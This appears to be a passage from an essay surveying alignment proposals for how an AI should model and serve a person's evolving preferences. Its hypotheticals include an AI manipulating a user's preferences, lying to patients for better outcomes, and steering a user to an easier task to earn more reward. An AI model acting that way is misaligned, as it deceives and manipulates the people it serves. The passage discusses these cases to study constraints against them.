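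Their model puts her preferences inside the history. At time t, xₜ is the state of the world, θₜ is her preferences, bₜ is her beliefs, aₜ is the AI's action, and mₜ is the way the AI presents information and options. Together these fix the probabilities for what comes next:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

The whole sequence is a trajectory τ. The AI tries to maximise its estimate of R*(τ), the person's true well-being over the trajectory, which nobody can observe directly. So the model still contains a single function over something very like a history. What Kanwal and Tran add is a set of constraints on how the AI may pursue it:

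- It must not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences, such as between short-term wants and lasting commitments.
- She must be able to endorse the trajectory when she looks back from its end.
- It may shift her preferences only so far and so fast.
- It must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

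If an AI hypnotises Ada into wanting only paperclips and then supplies them, she will endorse the trajectory at the end. The limit on influence rules out such trajectories. To apply it, the AI compares her expected preferences with those she would have under some baseline, and adds up the differences over time.

Whether the constraint allows an action can depend on the baseline. Suppose θ is Ada's enjoyment of long books, on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI tutor would raise it from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 over three months, and the constraint allows a total influence of at most 0.3. If the baseline is no tutor, her enjoyment would have stayed at 0.5, so the total difference is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the constraint forbids the AI tutor. If the baseline is a human tutor who would have brought her to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, the total difference is only 0.1 and the constraint allows the AI tutor.

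Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education, and that minimal intervention may be right elsewhere. They admit that a baseline of no intervention would protect an existing addiction. They leave the baseline, the tolerances and the measures of distance open, and say that each involves normative commitments. The choice of procedure therefore remains, but it is now divided among several parameters. This is some progress, because critics can argue about a baseline more easily than about an unexplained value of 0.8.

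They also discuss a rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues that is meant to avoid having to choose which of Ada's possible selves counts. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, but in realistic cases very few other policies may pass it.

### Disagreement without an end

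In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that there is a deeper set of values for people to discover. They call the assumption they reject the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents would come to agree if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. Their leading example of a proposal that relies on it is coherent extrapolated volition. They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry.

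The quilt metaphor comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a quilt than like seeing "something true and deep" more clearly. Opponents in a legislature can pass laws together because they follow the same procedures, even if they never agree on values. Leibo and colleagues propose four principles for designing AI in the same spirit. AI systems should have rich information about their context, communities should be able to customise them, they should keep learning from feedback, and many overlapping bodies should share authority over them. An AI assistant for a comedy writer could then risk an offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant.

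Their evidence is that many disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. This counts against easy convergence, but nobody has observed people deliberating for centuries in good conditions. The authors also concede that information and discussion can resolve some disagreements, which is hard to reconcile with their refusal to assume convergence on any question, even a factual one. For example, two people who disagree about which box holds Fred's diamond will presumably agree once they open both.

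Most of the argument concerns agreement between people, so it is a stronger objection to a single goal for humanity than to the idea that each person has her own utility function.

Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists, arguing that we can rigorously study which institutions prevent destructive conflict. But a society can be stable and unjust. They acknowledge that coercion and inertia sometimes hold societies together, and a slave-owning society might manage its conflicts well. If communities customise their AI systems, someone must also decide what a dissenter inside a community may refuse. People who disagree about that need a way to judge the answers, and preventing conflict is only one consideration.

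### A fixed floor and an open end

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, worry instead that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

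Their solution is a floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference can override. Competence is the AI's objective, and the other three limit how it may pursue it. Above the floor, the AI can adapt to different cultures and values. Each part of the floor has a test that doesn't depend on approval. Accuracy is tested against the facts and competence against results. The test for honesty is whether the AI's assertions match its own internal probabilities, and the test for lawfulness is whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

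Kazeev and Phan's rule makes honesty a constraint, so the AI may not lie however good the outcome. Subtracting a penalty for lies from U may not be enough to prevent lying. For example, exaggerating a treatment's benefits can make patients more likely to take it. If the exaggeration leads to an outcome worth 0.9, the truth leads to one worth 0.6, and U subtracts 0.2 for a lie, lying still scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.6.

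Kazeev and Phan object that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down", because its only test of correctness is what humanity would want. Knowing more and thinking faster already presuppose accuracy and competence, so the half of Kazeev and Phan's floor that requires these makes part of Yudkowsky's procedure explicit. The other half goes beyond his procedure, since they would forbid kind lies even if idealised humanity approved of them.

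The floor mostly idealises the AI and leaves Ada as she is. The user's goal determines what counts as competent help, and contested goals are among the trade-offs that Kazeev and Phan leave open, so the floor doesn't settle whether she should choose music or medicine. It may also exclude less than they hope. Physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, where an AI could accurately describe the harms of such punishment to a parent who wants obedience above all, and then help with it anyway, without lying or breaking the law. Ruling that out requires a judgement about how much the child's interests matter. Kazeev and Phan grant that even the decision to rely on external benchmarks belongs to a particular tradition.

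In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) keep a richer ideal, human flourishing, but don't assume that it extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. They borrow the idea of an attractor, a pattern of behaviour that a system tends to settle into. Most safety work pushes AI away from bad attractors such as flattery and manipulation. They want to add good ones, which can differ between people and contexts. Their design therefore deliberately includes several basins of attraction, a possibility that Herreshoff raised and that was a problem for anyone who wanted a single U.

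They also decline to choose between the main theories of well-being, which identify it with pleasure, satisfied desires, a list of objective goods, or the exercise of virtues and other human capacities. These theories conflict over cases such as the experience machines that Ada's brother favours, so someone has to decide between them. Laukkonen and colleagues leave that decision to users and communities. One person might pick an AI that simply follows instructions, and another might authorise one to hold her to her long-term aims.

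Ada's consent makes this much less paternalistic than having experts calculate a utility function for her. But the actual Ada makes the choice, with her present ignorance, and after ten years with the AI she chose, she may endorse it because it has shaped her. Being able to switch easily would protect her better, provided she remained the sort of person who might want to switch.

### Whether every agent needs a ranking anyway

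A defender of utility functions can reply that an agent always chooses one of its options over the others, so it acts on some ranking whether or not its designers wrote one down. On this view, accounts that reject a single utility function still contain one implicitly.

As a claim about behaviour, this is true, but Shah's construction showed that it contains very little information. A utility function that can fit any behaviour doesn't help us decide how an agent ought to act.

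An AI can serve Ada without a complete ranking of what is good for her, though the defender may mean that it needs one. Suppose she asks for help choosing between the army and the church, and the AI explains both careers and leaves the decision to her. The defender can say that the AI has ranked letting her decide above steering her, and can write a function that gives 1 to histories in which it lets her decide and 0 to the rest. The function gives the same score whichever career she then chooses, but this doesn't imply that the careers are equally good for her, because the function scores only the AI's conduct. The AI's ranking of its own conduct can be complete even if its account of her good has gaps.

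The reply is stronger when the AI's own preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that earns a reward for doing well at whatever task its user sets. Suppose it can earn 0.4 on the hard task Ada wants done and 0.9 on an easy one. If it adds up rewards across tasks, it gains 0.5 by talking her into the easy task. They adapt an idea of Thornley's and suggest giving the assistant complete preferences only between histories with the same sequence of tasks, and no preference between histories whose sequences differ. The assistant then has no reason to talk Ada out of the hard task.

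But it still has to speak or stay silent. If it tossed a coin whenever it had no preference, it would talk her out of the hard task half the time. It needs a further rule, such as leaving the task as she set it. The defender is therefore right that a gap doesn't remove the decision, but a rule about conduct can fill the gap in place of a judgement that one history is better than another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it remains unclear how to engineer such gaps at scale.

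The AI can't always leave the decision to Ada. Suppose she is unconscious and needs surgery at once, and the AI must choose between an operation that risks her singing voice and one that risks the steadiness of her hands. It could follow instructions she left earlier, or choose either operation without treating it as better, but the effect would still be to favour music or medicine. An AI that controlled the whole future would face such choices all the time.

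Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that nobody should build such a system. They argue that planning for everyone's combined preferences would be computationally intractable and would concentrate enormous power in the hands of whoever controlled the system. They want many AI systems with different roles, none of which has to choose among all possible histories, so the defender's premise would not hold. If someone builds the all-powerful system anyway, the norms of a good assistant will give it little guidance, and it will need some way to weigh Ada's possible selves against each other.
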